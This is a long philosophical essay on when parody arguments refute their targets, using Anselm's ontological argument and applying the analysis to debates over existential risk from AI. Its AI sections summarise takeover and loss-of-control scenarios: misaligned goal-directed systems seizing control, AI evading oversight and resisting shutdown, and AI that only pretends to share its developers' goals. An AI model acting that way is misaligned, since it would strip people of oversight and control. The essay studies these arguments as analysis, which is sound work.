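# When parody arguments succeed against reasoning about unprecedented risks

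## What a parody argument is and what it is aimed at

A parody argument follows the same pattern as another argument, called the target argument, but has a different subject and a conclusion nobody accepts. People use parody arguments to refute their targets. If a pattern of reasoning leads to nonsense about one subject, that is a reason to distrust it about another. Philosophers also use the term "parallel argument". The method goes back at least to the eleventh century, when the monk Gaunilo used it against Anselm of Canterbury's proof that God exists.

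Parody arguments are now common in disputes about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers warn that advanced AI systems could wipe out humanity or take permanent control of its future. Critics often reply that, by the same reasoning, governments should prepare for an alien invasion, or everyone should have believed the overpopulation forecasts of the 1960s.

### An everyday example

*Logical Analogies* (Govier 1985) discusses a dispute about marijuana. The American writer Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, about as many as there are heroin addicts, because nearly all addicts started with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts started by drinking water, often at an early age. By the same reasoning, water also leads to heroin and is a dangerous drug.

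The target is Podhoretz's argument, which infers from "nearly all heroin addicts did this first" that "doing this leads to heroin". Heidelberger's parody makes the same inference but replaces marijuana with water. Its premise is true, if anything more certain than the one about marijuana, but its conclusion is absurd. Since the inference fails for water, the addicts' history cannot by itself show that marijuana led them to heroin.

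Podhoretz's argument fails because its premise concerns the share of addicts who once smoked marijuana, while its conclusion depends on how much likelier a marijuana smoker is to end up on heroin than a similar person who never smoked it. The two figures can differ greatly, as they do with water, since almost no one who drinks it ever uses heroin.

Heidelberger's parody removes one reason for believing Podhoretz's conclusion, but it does not show that marijuana is harmless. A good study comparing smokers with non-smokers could still vindicate the conclusion.

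Gaunilo's reply to Anselm suggests that parody is useful to a critic who thinks an argument is faulty but cannot locate the fault. Anselm reasoned, roughly, that a being than which no greater can be conceived exists at least in the mind of anyone who understands the phrase. Existing in reality is greater than existing in the mind alone, so if the being existed only in the mind, one could conceive of something greater than it, which is impossible. The being must therefore exist in reality as well. Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of an island than which no greater island can be conceived. Many readers feel sure that something is wrong with Anselm's proof long before they can say what, and the parody shows that there is a fault without identifying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, a critic who can show that a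 premise is false or a step invalid has a better objection than parody and should use it.

### What it is easily confused with

In a strict *reductio ad absurdum*, the critic derives a contradiction from the opponent's own premises. Nicholas Rescher gives an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*. Suppose that dividing some nonzero number x by zero gave a definite quantity Q. Then x would equal 0 × Q, which is zero, contradicting the assumption that x is not zero. The subject stays the same throughout, and the supposition has to be rejected. Heidelberger derives no such contradiction from Podhoretz's argument. It would be silly to believe that marijuana and water both lead to heroin, but not contradictory. Rescher also allows looser senses of the term, in which the consequence is merely false or ridiculous and the thing refuted may be a way of reasoning.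 A parody argument is a reductio in those senses. The strict sense should still be kept separate, because someone caught in a contradiction has to give something up, while someone faced with a parody can instead accept the odd conclusion or deny that the two arguments are alike.

A counterexample is a single case that falsifies a general claim, as an ostrich falsifies "all birds fly". *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008), in the journal *Argumentation*, compares parody with two other ways of refuting an argument, one of them the counterexample. Parody can work even when the target contains no universal claim. Podhoretz wrote "very few", so finding one heroin addict who never smoked marijuana would not weaken his argument, but the parody weakens it a great deal. Some philosophers have thought that Heidelberger's reply makes sense only if Podhoretz meant his premises to guarantee his conclusion.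 Govier disagrees, and she seems right, because moving from a correlation to a cause is a general kind of step even when it yields only a probable conclusion, so a parallel case can put it in doubt. This matters for AI because hardly anyone offers a proof of catastrophe, and the arguments reach only probable conclusions.

A parody differs from an ordinary argument from analogy, which reasons that if two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, the other plausibly has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) has an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who observed in 1785 that other planets resemble the Earth in orbiting the sun and turning on an axis, and concluded that they might well have living creatures on them. His conclusion gets stronger the more the planets resemble the Earth. Heidelberger's conclusion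 is about an argument, so it needs only the two steps of reasoning to be alike, and it doesn't matter that water hardly resembles marijuana. A useful reply to a parody therefore names a difference that affects the reasoning, and it is weak to say only that the parody's subject is very different from the target's.

Ridicule is the hardest to separate from parody arguments, because good parodies are often funny. Fortune (2016) reported a much-repeated remark by Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese web company Baidu: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng compared one worry to a sillier one without copying anyone's premises. His joke implies that dangerous machines were too far off in 2016 to be worth his attention, though he conceded in the same talk that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. Settling that claim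 requires asking how fast the technology is moving. Without the humor, Heidelberger's reply still has premises to check and an inference to examine, while Ng's remark is only an estimate of how far off the danger is.

### Why unprecedented risks attract parodies

Most forecasts of harm rest on counting past events. A motor insurer prices a policy from the accident records of similar drivers, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong has to dispute the records. Counting can help even with an event no one has witnessed. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often a catastrophic one should occur.

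Both examples appear in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that neither method works for human extinction caused by AI, because no past event is similar enough and no theory of technological progress and government compares with the physics of impacts. In their view, that leaves only personal judgement expressed as a number. Someone who thinks this is too harsh on forecasters can still accept the starting point. Extinction through AI is an unprecedented risk, meaning a possible harm of a kind that has never happened, so there is no direct frequency from which to calculate its probability.

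The case for taking such a risk seriously therefore has to rest largely on reasoning. Critics have no accident records to dispute, but they can apply the same reasoning to a subject where everyone already knows the answer. They only have to show that the reasoning used to conclude that AI will turn out badly would also lead to conclusions that nobody believes. They don't have to show that AI will turn out safe.

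That makes parody convenient, but it also limits what a critic gains by it. If a critic refutes a bad argument that red cars crash more often, the insurer can fall back on the general accident rate. There is no agreed rate to fall back on when a critic refutes an argument for expecting catastrophe from AI, so the refutation removes one reason to expect disaster without providing a reason to expect safety.

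### The main target

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people have argued that AI poses one, in many versions, and a parody needs a definite text to copy. A convenient one comes from Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote the case down in order to look for holes in it, drawing on a large number of conversations with people who worry about AI. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. In slightly shortened form, her three premises are these:

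1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they would be able to take control of it from humans.

The main argument for the first premise is economic. A system that can take an objective and work out the steps for itself saves its owner the trouble of doing so. The argument for the second premise is that nobody knows how to give a powerful system exactly the goals one wants, and training may well leave it with different ones. A system that ends up pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend is usually called misaligned AI. The argument for the third premise is that greater intelligence brings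 greater power, either suddenly or through a slow accumulation of resources.

All three premises begin with "if", and none of them is about whether anyone will build superhuman AI in the first place. They are also all matters of degree. As a rough reading, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the three steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The chance of catastrophe by this route, given that people build such systems, is then about

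p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

With 90% for each step the product is about 73%. With 50% for each it is 12.5%. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show how two people can accept the same pattern of argument and come away with very different levels of alarm. Grace herself ends up thinking existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, while not seeing how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. A parody that embarrasses people who are nearly certain of doom may leave her position where it was. (She also tries a parody of her own, with corporations in place of AI systems.)

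Experts have not agreed on a figure since. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on more than a hundred contributing experts, includes loss of control among its scenarios. According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, this may occur if AI systems develop the ability to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. The scenario is close to Grace's third premise, but it specifies the abilities involved. The experts' views on its likelihood vary widely; some call it implausible, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its account of the report.

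### Two claims that need different parodies

The three premises support a probability claim: catastrophe from AI is likely, or at least likely enough to worry about. People who want action on AI often make a further claim about stakes, which is that even a small chance of extinction justifies large costs to reduce it. The reasoning behind the stakes claim has nothing to do with how AI systems acquire goals. It runs through expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

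EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes and the v's are their values. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all of the roughly eight billion people alive will die, the expected loss is eight million lives, not counting future generations. A policy that halved the chance would save four million lives in expectation, so by this reckoning it would be worth a great deal of money, even though the disaster would almost certainly not have happened anyway.

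One can hold either claim without the other. Someone who puts the risk at 10% over the next few decades doesn't need to reason about tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject such estimates as unreliable, agree that a risk of that size would obviously be a top priority for society. Someone else may think the three premises are weak, put the risk at one in a hundred thousand, and still favour heavy spending because so much is at stake.

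So a critic has to choose a parody that fits the claim. The best-known parallel against the stakes claim is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to oblige a person to act on an incredible story. It has little force against anyone whose probability is not tiny. Freitas-Groff (2023) compared AI with various sets of past cases, got starting estimates of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for AI-caused extinction by 2070, and concluded that the risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging. A critic who disagrees has to dispute those estimates, which means arguing about the probability claim. Some parallels can be used against either claim. For example, someone who points out that governments make no plans against alien invasion may mean that nobody has good evidence of hostile aliens, or that enormous stakes alone do not oblige anyone to act.

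## The conditions a parallel argument must meet to refute

Heidelberger's argument about water is plainly bad, but Heidelberger made it up himself, and Podhoretz might ask what it has to do with him. Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, answer that a critic who offers a parody is also making a second argument, one about arguments. The critic's claim is that the target and the parody are alike in whatever makes reasoning of that kind good or bad, so that they stand or fall together. That claim needs defending like any other. Written out, it looks something like this:

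1. The parody's conclusion is false.
2. The parody's premises are at least as well supported as the target's.
3. So this way of reasoning can lead from premises as good as the target's to a falsehood.
4. The target uses the same way of reasoning.
5. Nothing about the target's subject makes the reasoning safer there.
6. So the target's premises do not give a good enough reason to believe its conclusion.

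Four conditions follow from these steps. First, the two arguments must share a rule of inference. Second, the parody's premises must have at least as much support as the target's (premise parity). Third, people must know on grounds independent of the dispute that the parody's conclusion is false. Fourth, there must be no relevant difference between the two cases, meaning one that explains why the reasoning could fail in one and hold in the other. Fifth, the critic must also attack the strongest form of the target, because nobody needs to defend a weaker one.

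### What a single failure proves

How much one false conclusion shows depends on the kind of reasoning. Philosophers have used parallels against arguments meant as strict proofs, in *The Miracle of Theism* and elsewhere, and André Juthe's *Refutation by Parallel Argument* collects several. One is Ted Sider's reply to an argument for the soul that he reconstructs from Richard Swinburne. The argument is that necessarily, if I go on existing without any of the physical stuff I used to be made of, I have a soul; it is possible that I go on existing in that way; therefore I have a soul. Sider's parallel is that necessarily, if Bill Clinton is a bachelor, he is unmarried; it is possible that he is a bachelor; therefore he is unmarried. Both premises are true, but Clinton is married. A form of argument is valid only if true premises never lead to a false conclusion, so this one case shows that the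 form is invalid.

Even with a deductive argument, a parallel refutes its target only if the target has nothing to rely on except the form the parallel copies. "This is red, so it is coloured" and "this is red, so it is square" share the bare form "this is F, so it is G", but nobody gives up the first inference because the second is hopeless. Woods and Hudak use the colour example to concede that not every good inference owes its validity to its form. The argument about souls does seem to rely only on its form, because nothing in the idea of a soul helps to get from "possibly" to "actually".

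One failure is much weaker evidence against reasoning that yields only probable conclusions. In Juthe's example, a doctor sees that Jane has red spots and a fever and concludes that she has measles. His point is that such reasoning allows for exceptions. A second patient with spots, a fever and some other illness does not discredit it. Similarly, a parody with a false conclusion might be one of the occasional errors that a decent rule of thumb produces.

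Heidelberger's parody is stronger because its water example isn't an isolated failure. The inference would also fail for bread or shoes, since nearly everyone has used these things, including addicts. A critic of a non-deductive argument needs a reason like this to think the failure is typical. The arguments for expecting catastrophe from AI are non-deductive, so one absurd parallel can't refute them merely by sharing their form.

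### Which part of the target has to stay the same

Every parody changes something in the original argument, so the dispute soon turns to whether the change matters. Govier calls the part that must stay the same the "core" of the argument. Her example comes from Penelope Leach, a British writer on childcare. Defenders of group care for children under three had argued that toddlers adapt to it and develop normally. Leach replied that a thirteen-year-old girl who has to run the household after her mother's death also adapts and, after a fashion, develops, but no one concludes that the responsibility is good for her.

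Leach kept "they adapt, so it is acceptable" and replaced nearly everything else. A defender of nurseries could object that she replaced too much, since the girl is bereaved and a nursery has trained staff. If the defender relied only on the fact that toddlers adapt, the objection fails and Leach has refuted the argument. If the defender also relied on the quality of the staff, Leach has not yet answered the argument.

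No procedure automatically extracts an argument's core. Govier points out that logicians face the same difficulty, because they must judge which features an argument depends on before they can put it into symbols. She compares this judgement to seeing that a blue circle and a red circle have the same shape.

Juthe goes further and denies that the two arguments need to share a logical form. His best evidence is a parody by J. L. Mackie. It targets a moral argument for God that Henry Sidgwick had stated without endorsing. The argument's premises are that what I have most reason to do is always what best secures my own happiness, that it is also always what morality requires, and that the two would sometimes conflict without a moral government of the universe. Its conclusion is that the universe has a moral government. Mackie imagines a general who accepts that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming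 strength, his army must withdraw or be wiped out. The general also holds that he must not let the army be wiped out and must not betray his allies by withdrawing. He concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength.

Sidgwick's argument is valid as it stands and the general's is not, so they can't have the same form. But both use a judgement about what it is reasonable to do as evidence about the facts, and once Mackie has pointed this out, it is hard to take either argument seriously. "The same rule of inference" therefore has to mean the same reason for moving from the premises to the conclusion, whatever the grammatical form. Mackie's case also calls for a small amendment to the condition about false conclusions. The general's conclusion that the enemy is weak may be true, but it is absurd to believe it on his grounds, and a parody can also work by showing that kind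 of absurdity.

### What goes wrong when a condition is missing

Two arguments can be worded in the same way without relying on the same rule. Govier compares two such arguments. In the first, Joe is famous, anyone famous is rich, and so Joe is rich. In the second, Sherlock Holmes is fictional, anyone fictional is real, and so Sherlock Holmes is real. The second argument is ridiculous, but it does not undermine the first. Govier thinks most philosophers would refuse to treat "real" and "fictional" as ordinary properties like wealth and fame, and so would doubt that the two arguments have the same form.

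The Holmes argument also lacks premise parity, because it relies on the false premise that some fictional people are real. When a parody has a premise less plausible than any in the target argument, that premise explains the absurd conclusion, so the absurdity gives no reason to doubt the inference.

This can spoil quite a good parody. James Fieser, whom Juthe also discusses, was attacking a design argument for God. Conditions that sustain life are probable if God exists and improbable if he does not; we should accept whichever hypothesis makes the evidence more probable; so we should accept that God exists. Fieser replaced life with the technology for building pyramids, and God with aliens. But a believer can answer that archaeologists know a fair amount about how the Egyptians cut and moved stone, so the pyramids are not improbable without aliens. A lottery makes a better parody. Ann's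 win is nearly certain if she rigged the draw, and has a chance of perhaps one in ten million if she didn't. By the same rule, she rigged it, and so did every other winner. Nobody will dispute the premises this time, and the fault is plain as well: the rule ignores how likely the rigging was before the draw. (Critics of one argument for expecting AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals took similar care over parity, in a parody about overfitting.)

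A parody argument needs a conclusion known to be false, so it can fail with an audience that accepts the conclusion. Harry Gensler argued that if you are consistent and think abortion is normally permissible, you must consent to the idea of having been aborted. You do not consent to it, he reasoned, so if you are consistent, you will not think abortion is normally permissible. Bryan Wilson replied with the same argument about contraception, using the idea of having had one's own conception prevented. Most readers think contraception is permissible, so the parallel gives them a reason to doubt Gensler's argument. A strict Catholic, however, already rejects contraception and may accept Wilson's argument as another reason to do so.

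The grounds for calling the parody's conclusion false must also be independent of the dispute. A critic who disbelieves the conclusion only because this kind of reasoning seems untrustworthy has assumed what the parody was meant to show. This is a serious problem for arguments about the future, because if a parody ends in another forecast, there is no record yet to show that the forecast is absurd. Some parodies avoid the problem by reaching a conclusion that contradicts the target's, so that the two cannot both be right, as the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager does.

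Any two cases differ in thousands of ways, but only some of the differences matter. Woods and Hudak say that a difference matters only if it affects the argument's validity. They apply this test to the analogy in Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion, one of the best known in modern ethics. A society of music lovers kidnaps you, and you wake up connected to an unconscious violinist who will die unless he shares your kidneys. Surely you may disconnect him, although he has a right to life. Thomson infers that a woman pregnant through rape may end the pregnancy, even if the fetus has a right to life.

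According to Woods and Hudak, the verdict about the violinist depends on details that pregnancy generally lacks. The connection may last for nine years or forever, you can barely move, and you have no privacy, social life or way to earn a living. They doubt that a version without these details would still yield Thomson's verdict. Some of their claims about pregnancy are easy to dispute (women have certainly lost jobs because of it), but they use a good procedure, which is to remove from the parody everything that has no counterpart in the target and see whether the conclusion still seems absurd.

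The most common of these mistakes is failing to attack an argument's strongest form. People seldom state all their premises, so a critic has to fill the gaps. Filling them with the silliest assumptions makes a parody easy to write but also easy to ignore. Juthe notes that arguments in everyday conversation are often so vague that even their proponents have not settled on the exact structure. The critic then does best to parody the version the proponent would keep after an hour's thought.

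### How far a failed parallel should change one's mind

A small calculation shows what the conditions contribute. The numbers are only an illustration. Let G be the proposition that the shared pattern of reasoning is reliable, and suppose that someone starts out undecided, giving G a probability of 0.5. If the pattern is reliable, a parody with good premises would have a false conclusion with probability 0.1. If it is unreliable, the probability is 0.7. On learning that the conclusion is false, this person should revise the probability of G to

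P(G | false) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125.

Now suppose that the parody's premises are weak. Weak premises lead to false conclusions whether or not the pattern is any good, so let the probability be 0.7 either way:

P(G | false) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5.

The conclusion is as absurd as before, but this person has learned nothing about the pattern from it. How strongly a false conclusion counts against the pattern depends on how much more likely that conclusion is if the pattern is bad than if it is good. It is seven times as likely in the first case and equally likely in the second.

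Someone who began at 0.9, perhaps because the pattern had worked well elsewhere, would come down to about 0.56 after the good parody and could reasonably keep giving the pattern some weight. The parody also has less effect if the person is unsure that its conclusion is false. If separate evidence makes them only 60% sure of that, the probability of G falls from 0.5 only to 0.375, rather than to 0.125.

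A second successful parody would take the undecided person from 0.125 to 0.02 if it fails independently of the first. Most parodies are not independent. The bread parody, for example, adds very little after the water parody because it fails for the same reason. G concerns the pattern that the target argument and the parody share, so none of these figures applies to the target if a relevant difference separates the two.

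### Anselm's proof and the lost island

Over nine centuries, philosophers have probably tested Gaunilo's island against these conditions more thoroughly than any other parody. *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* (Speaks 2005) outlines the reply as the claim that if Anselm's proof were sound, there would be an equally sound proof of a greatest conceivable island, and that there is no such proof. The reply depends on that conditional, which can be checked by setting the two arguments side by side, here in a shortened version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording.

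| Anselm's argument | The island parody |
|---|---|
| Whoever hears "that than which no greater can be conceived" understands the words. | Whoever hears "that island than which no greater island can be conceived" understands the words. |
| Whatever a person understands exists in the understanding. | Whatever a person understands exists in the understanding. |
| If it exists in the understanding, one can conceive of it as existing in reality. | If the island exists in the understanding, one can conceive of it as existing in reality. |
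| Real existence makes it greater than it would be in the understanding alone. | Real existence makes the island greater than it would be in the understanding alone. |
| Nobody can conceive of anything greater than it. | Nobody can conceive of an island greater than it. |
| So it exists in reality. | So the island exists in reality. |

Anselm's proof and its parody use the same rule of inference. To reject the parody while keeping the proof, a defender must therefore find a true premise in the proof whose counterpart in the parody is false. The defender must also be able to persuade an atheist of this difference, since Anselm directed the proof against a "fool" who denies that God exists.

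The modern wording in the table corrects a weakness in Gaunilo's original parody. *In Behalf of the Fool* describes an island of untold riches that is "more excellent than all lands", and argues that if it did not exist, any real land would be more excellent than it. Anselm had written of a being than which nothing greater can be *conceived*, which is a stronger description than "greater than everything else". Because Gaunilo used the weaker description, his argument could fail without Anselm's failing too.

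Anselm first boasts that if anyone can apply his reasoning to anything other than God, he will find that person the lost island, "not to be lost again". He also argues that a being than which nothing greater can be conceived could have no beginning and no parts, whereas anything with a beginning or parts can be conceived not to exist, and an island has both. This difference is real, but beginnings and parts appear nowhere in the table, so it can't explain why the reasoning there would work for God and fail for an island. It belongs to another argument, which Anselm develops in his reply.

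Charles Hartshorne defended that other kind of argument in the twentieth century. He held that a "necessarily existing island" is a contradiction because islands depend on causes that might have failed to operate. Grim (1982), in *In Behalf of 'In Behalf of the Fool'*, replied with an island that does not have to exist necessarily. Grim defines a marvellous island as one that, if it is possible, exists in every possible world where milk is white. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been. Milk is white in our world, so if the island is possible, it exists here. It may be missing from worlds with green milk, so it does not exist necessarily.

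In the most discussed reply, Alvin Plantinga argues that the parody describes something impossible. The things that make islands great, such as palm trees and coconuts, have no intrinsic maximum, because another island could always have twice as many. "The greatest possible island" would then be as impossible as "the greatest natural number". Knowledge does have a maximum, which is knowing everything, so Anselm's being avoids this problem.

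This is the right kind of reply, because if true it shows why the reasoning could fail for islands in particular, but it faces several objections. Past a certain point, more palm trees make an island worse. Grim accuses Plantinga of assuming that the best thing must be best in each of its parts, as if the best novelist had to have the best physique. An island might be greatest with some balance of size, trees and beaches, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we can't rule out a best balance in advance. Even an incoherent phrase might be understood, since people understand "the greatest natural number" well enough to prove that there isn't one.

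Brian Garrett proposed in 2013 that the perfect island is the one of ideal size, with the ideal number of coconuts. Danielyan, in *On behalf of St Anselm*, objected that there is no single ideal size, because for any island ideal for a population of N, one can conceive a greater one, ideal for N + 1. Crimi (2017), in *Ideally sized islands*, replied that an ideal ratio of good features would be enough, whatever the size. Danielyan (2021), in *On the Inherent Incoherence of Gaunilo's Island*, rejected this too and argued that the problem lies in the idea of an island, or of anything else finite and bounded.

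Even if islands have no intrinsic maximum of greatness, as Plantinga objects, a critic of Anselm can use another example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the score on a test than which no greater score on that test can be conceived. A test with a maximum mark has an intrinsic maximum, but it would be strange to prove by reflection alone that somebody got full marks. Against modern versions of Anselm's argument, which start from the premise that God is possible, Grim uses an island with 40,000 palm trees, each yielding 1,000 large coconuts a year, and does not claim that it is the greatest. He also argues that Plantinga's objection applies to omnipotence. If power includes power over people, and there is no greatest possible number of people, then omnipotence has no intrinsic maximum either.

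So a relevant difference has to separate the target from every parody a critic could build on the same pattern, not just the first one proposed. The lack of an intrinsic maximum separates God from only some of these parodies.

### Whether the critic must find the fault

Gaunilo's readers often feel that his parody works but cannot say which row of the table is at fault. Bertrand Russell observed that it is easier to be convinced that arguments like the one Gaunilo parodied are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. A parody can refute an argument without identifying the error. Juthe argues this using Mackie's general. The parallel reveals that Sidgwick's argument depends on some false unstated premise, and would do so even if nobody ever managed to formulate that premise.

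A critic should still be careful in describing what a parody has shown. Grim denies that parodies show the ontological argument to be invalid, because a valid argument has valid parodies too. He thinks parodies of the modern versions show that the premise "it is possible that God exists" only looks harmless. Granting that something is possible ordinarily commits a person to very little, but here the definition makes existence follow from possibility, for God, the island and any number of other beings, such as one maximally obsessed with postage stamps. A believer can consistently accept that God is possible and deny that the others are, but then owes a reason for treating them differently, which the argument does not provide.

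Finding the fault is still worthwhile. Where the reasoning is only probable, it is the best way to tell a typical failure from an unlucky one. It also lets the critic check whether a repaired version of the target has the same defect. There is also a social reason to find it, since Juthe reports research in which audiences judged speakers who rebutted a point with a mocking analogy less ethical and less competent than speakers who made the same point without one.

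### Two ways out, and their price

Someone facing a good parody can accept its conclusion. This reply was familiar in twelfth-century Tibet, where the logician Phya pa often argued by parallels. Hugon (2008), in *Arguments by Parallels in the Epistemological Works of Phya pa*, counts 65 such arguments in one treatise of 96 folios. In his debates, one party answers each statement with a matching statement about another subject, often one as remote as cows or plants. The attack fails if the other party actually holds the supposedly absurd view and can reply, "since we admit that, how is it similar?"

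In one of these exchanges, which concerns smoke, it would be absurd to say that establishing smoke in a kitchen establishes mountain smoke there. The attacker offers as a parallel that denying smoke in a river would mean denying mountain smoke there. The defender rightly agrees, because denying the general also denies the particular. Accepting this consequence does not weaken the defender's position, and it shows a difference between affirming and denying that the attacker had overlooked.

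Accepting a parody's conclusion usually commits the defender to more. In the conference paper *Biting Gaunilo's Bullet* (2015), Sutton recommends that Anselm accept that Gaunilo's perfect island exists. Sutton observes that Gaunilo assumes, without argument, that it does not. Anselm was also a follower of Plato, whose theory, as Sutton reads it, includes a perfect island just as it includes a perfect bed. But the same reasoning yields a perfect specimen of every kind that allows for greatness, which Sutton welcomes as a new argument for Platonism. Readers who want a proof of God and are not already Platonists will probably find this too much to accept.

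A critic can also choose a parody whose conclusion the target's defender cannot accept. Grim defines three gods, each omnipotent, omniscient and morally perfect, each existing necessarily if it is possible, and each distinct from the other two. If all three are possible, then all three exist, which Anselm could hardly have accepted, though he could perhaps have accepted the existence of an island.

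The alternative is to add a premise that is true of the target's subject and false of the parody's. Woods and Hudak call it notorious that adding a premise can rescue any invalid argument. For example, adding "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion" makes the argument valid, but anyone who doubted the inference will doubt the new premise just as much. To be worthwhile, an added premise needs support beyond its usefulness in excluding the parody.

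Adding a step to fend off a parody also gives an opponent one more thing to deny. Katja Grace's three steps towards catastrophe from AI, at 90% each, have a joint probability of about 73%. If a defender adds a fourth step with a probability of 80% given the others, the joint probability falls to about 58%, unless the addition also makes one of the earlier steps more likely.

Sometimes the new premise makes the old ones unnecessary. If Podhoretz had answered Heidelberger with a good study comparing marijuana smokers with non-smokers, he could have left out the addicts' histories.

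## The alien invasion parallel and the support for its premises

In 2023 a group of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hodan Omaar, in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous*, a column for the Center for Data Innovation, replied the same week that by this logic governments should also prepare for an alien invasion. She chose a parody, she explains, because it is tricky to refute a claim about the future when a thing can be possible without being probable. Side by side, the two arguments run roughly like this:

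| The case for making AI a priority | The alien parody |
|---|---|
| Experts think companies may soon build superintelligent AI, given the rapid progress and the race between them. | Many astronomers think intelligent aliens may exist, given the billions of galaxies and the thousands of planets already found around other stars. |
| Such systems might be hostile, or might push people aside in a competition for land and energy. | Advanced aliens might be nomads who conquer and colonise planets, as the physicist Stephen Hawking warned. |
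| So governments should make extinction by AI a global priority. | So governments should make alien invasion a global priority. |

Nations continue to explore space, and no government stops companies from building better spacecraft for fear of attracting a hostile alien species. Omaar concludes that governments should not slow down AI either. Government inaction can't prove that restrictions on spaceflight are unnecessary, because governments neglect real dangers too, but few readers will want to defend such restrictions.

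The two premises in the top row don't match. The premise about AI concerns its arrival here fairly soon, while the premise about aliens concerns their existence anywhere in the universe at any time. For the alien premise to match, astronomers would have to think that aliens may reach Earth in the near future, and Omaar cites none who does. The parody does work if we weaken the AI premise to claim only that superintelligent AI is possible in principle, since nobody should make something a global priority merely because it could exist and might be deadly if it did.

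### Three charges against the alarm

Omaar's image carries several complaints at once, and they apply to different versions of the AI argument.

One complaint, that possibility is not probability, applies to anyone who argues that governments must act because extinction can't be ruled out. A satirical forum post from about the same time parodies this reasoning with the claim that nobody can prove that aliens aren't on their way to destroy the Earth. A sceptic in the post asks why the aliens would put all their resources into weapons rather than entertainment, and why they would want ours if their own are unlimited. Any answer would be made up, whereas the same questions about AI have at least tentative answers. A program doesn't need entertainment, and a powerful one whose sole objective was to make as many phones as possible could use any material it could get. Whether anyone will build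 such a program is disputed, but that dispute is about likelihood. Katja Grace's three premises are also claims about what is likely, and they are supported by reasons, so a parody of them would need comparable reasons to think that aliens are probably coming.

Omaar also implies that expert worry is not evidence. That objection applies to the 2023 statement, which contained no argument, so anyone it persuaded was relying on the signatories. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* makes the same complaint about a survey in which respondents estimated the risk of uncontrolled AI without giving evidence. But an expert's worry is some evidence if the expert would have been less worried had the facts been different. Hawking had never observed an alien, and he would have issued his warning whether or not aliens were on their way. AI researchers work with the forerunners of the systems they fear,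 so what they see can raise or lower their alarm. Their worry therefore deserves more weight than Hawking's, but less than an engineer's worry about a familiar kind of bridge, since no AI researcher has experience of a system able to take control from people.

The remaining charge, from Richard Hanania's *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, is that anyone who tells an elaborate story has the burden of showing that it is plausible. This is a sensible rule about belief, since otherwise sceptics would have to disprove every invasion story anyone wrote. It is enough to dismiss the reply "you can't prove it won't happen", but it is much weaker against someone who has offered reasons, because the critic then has to examine them.

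A rule about belief also doesn't settle who has to prove what before someone acts. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and the regulator doesn't have to prove it harmful. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb didn't exist yet, but that would have been a poor objection to their concern. People who build a powerful technology can owe others a similar check, but in the case of an alien invasion there is nobody to ask for one.

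### Long chains of assumptions

Hanania draws his own alien parallel, with the belief that aliens have already visited Earth. This belief, he writes, requires accepting that superintelligent aliens exist, that they would want to come here, that physics allows the journey, that it would be worthwhile for them, and that they are incompetent enough to keep getting caught but never in a way that makes their presence obvious. He thinks predictions of doom from AI have the same weakness, because a sceptic needs to be right about only one objection for the whole prediction to fail.

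He lists eight objections with probabilities that he cheerfully says he made up. They range from 10% for the idea that AI will simply be benevolent to 35% for the idea that research will stagnate. The chance that all eight are wrong is then

0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.12.

Hanania then allows a 40% chance that nothing could be done about the danger even in theory and another 40% chance that politics would get in the way. That leaves about a 4% chance of a catastrophe that people could do something to prevent.

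The multiplication treats the objections as independent, but they aren't. Hanania suspects that one of them (AI won't seek power unless somebody programs it to) is a special case of another (alignment will turn out to be easy), and that his two objections about the nature and limits of intelligence are closely related. Keeping only the likelier objection from each pair raises the result from 12% to about 22%. He replies that one could also split the objections more finely and get a lower figure, which is true, but then the answer depends on how the list is drawn up.

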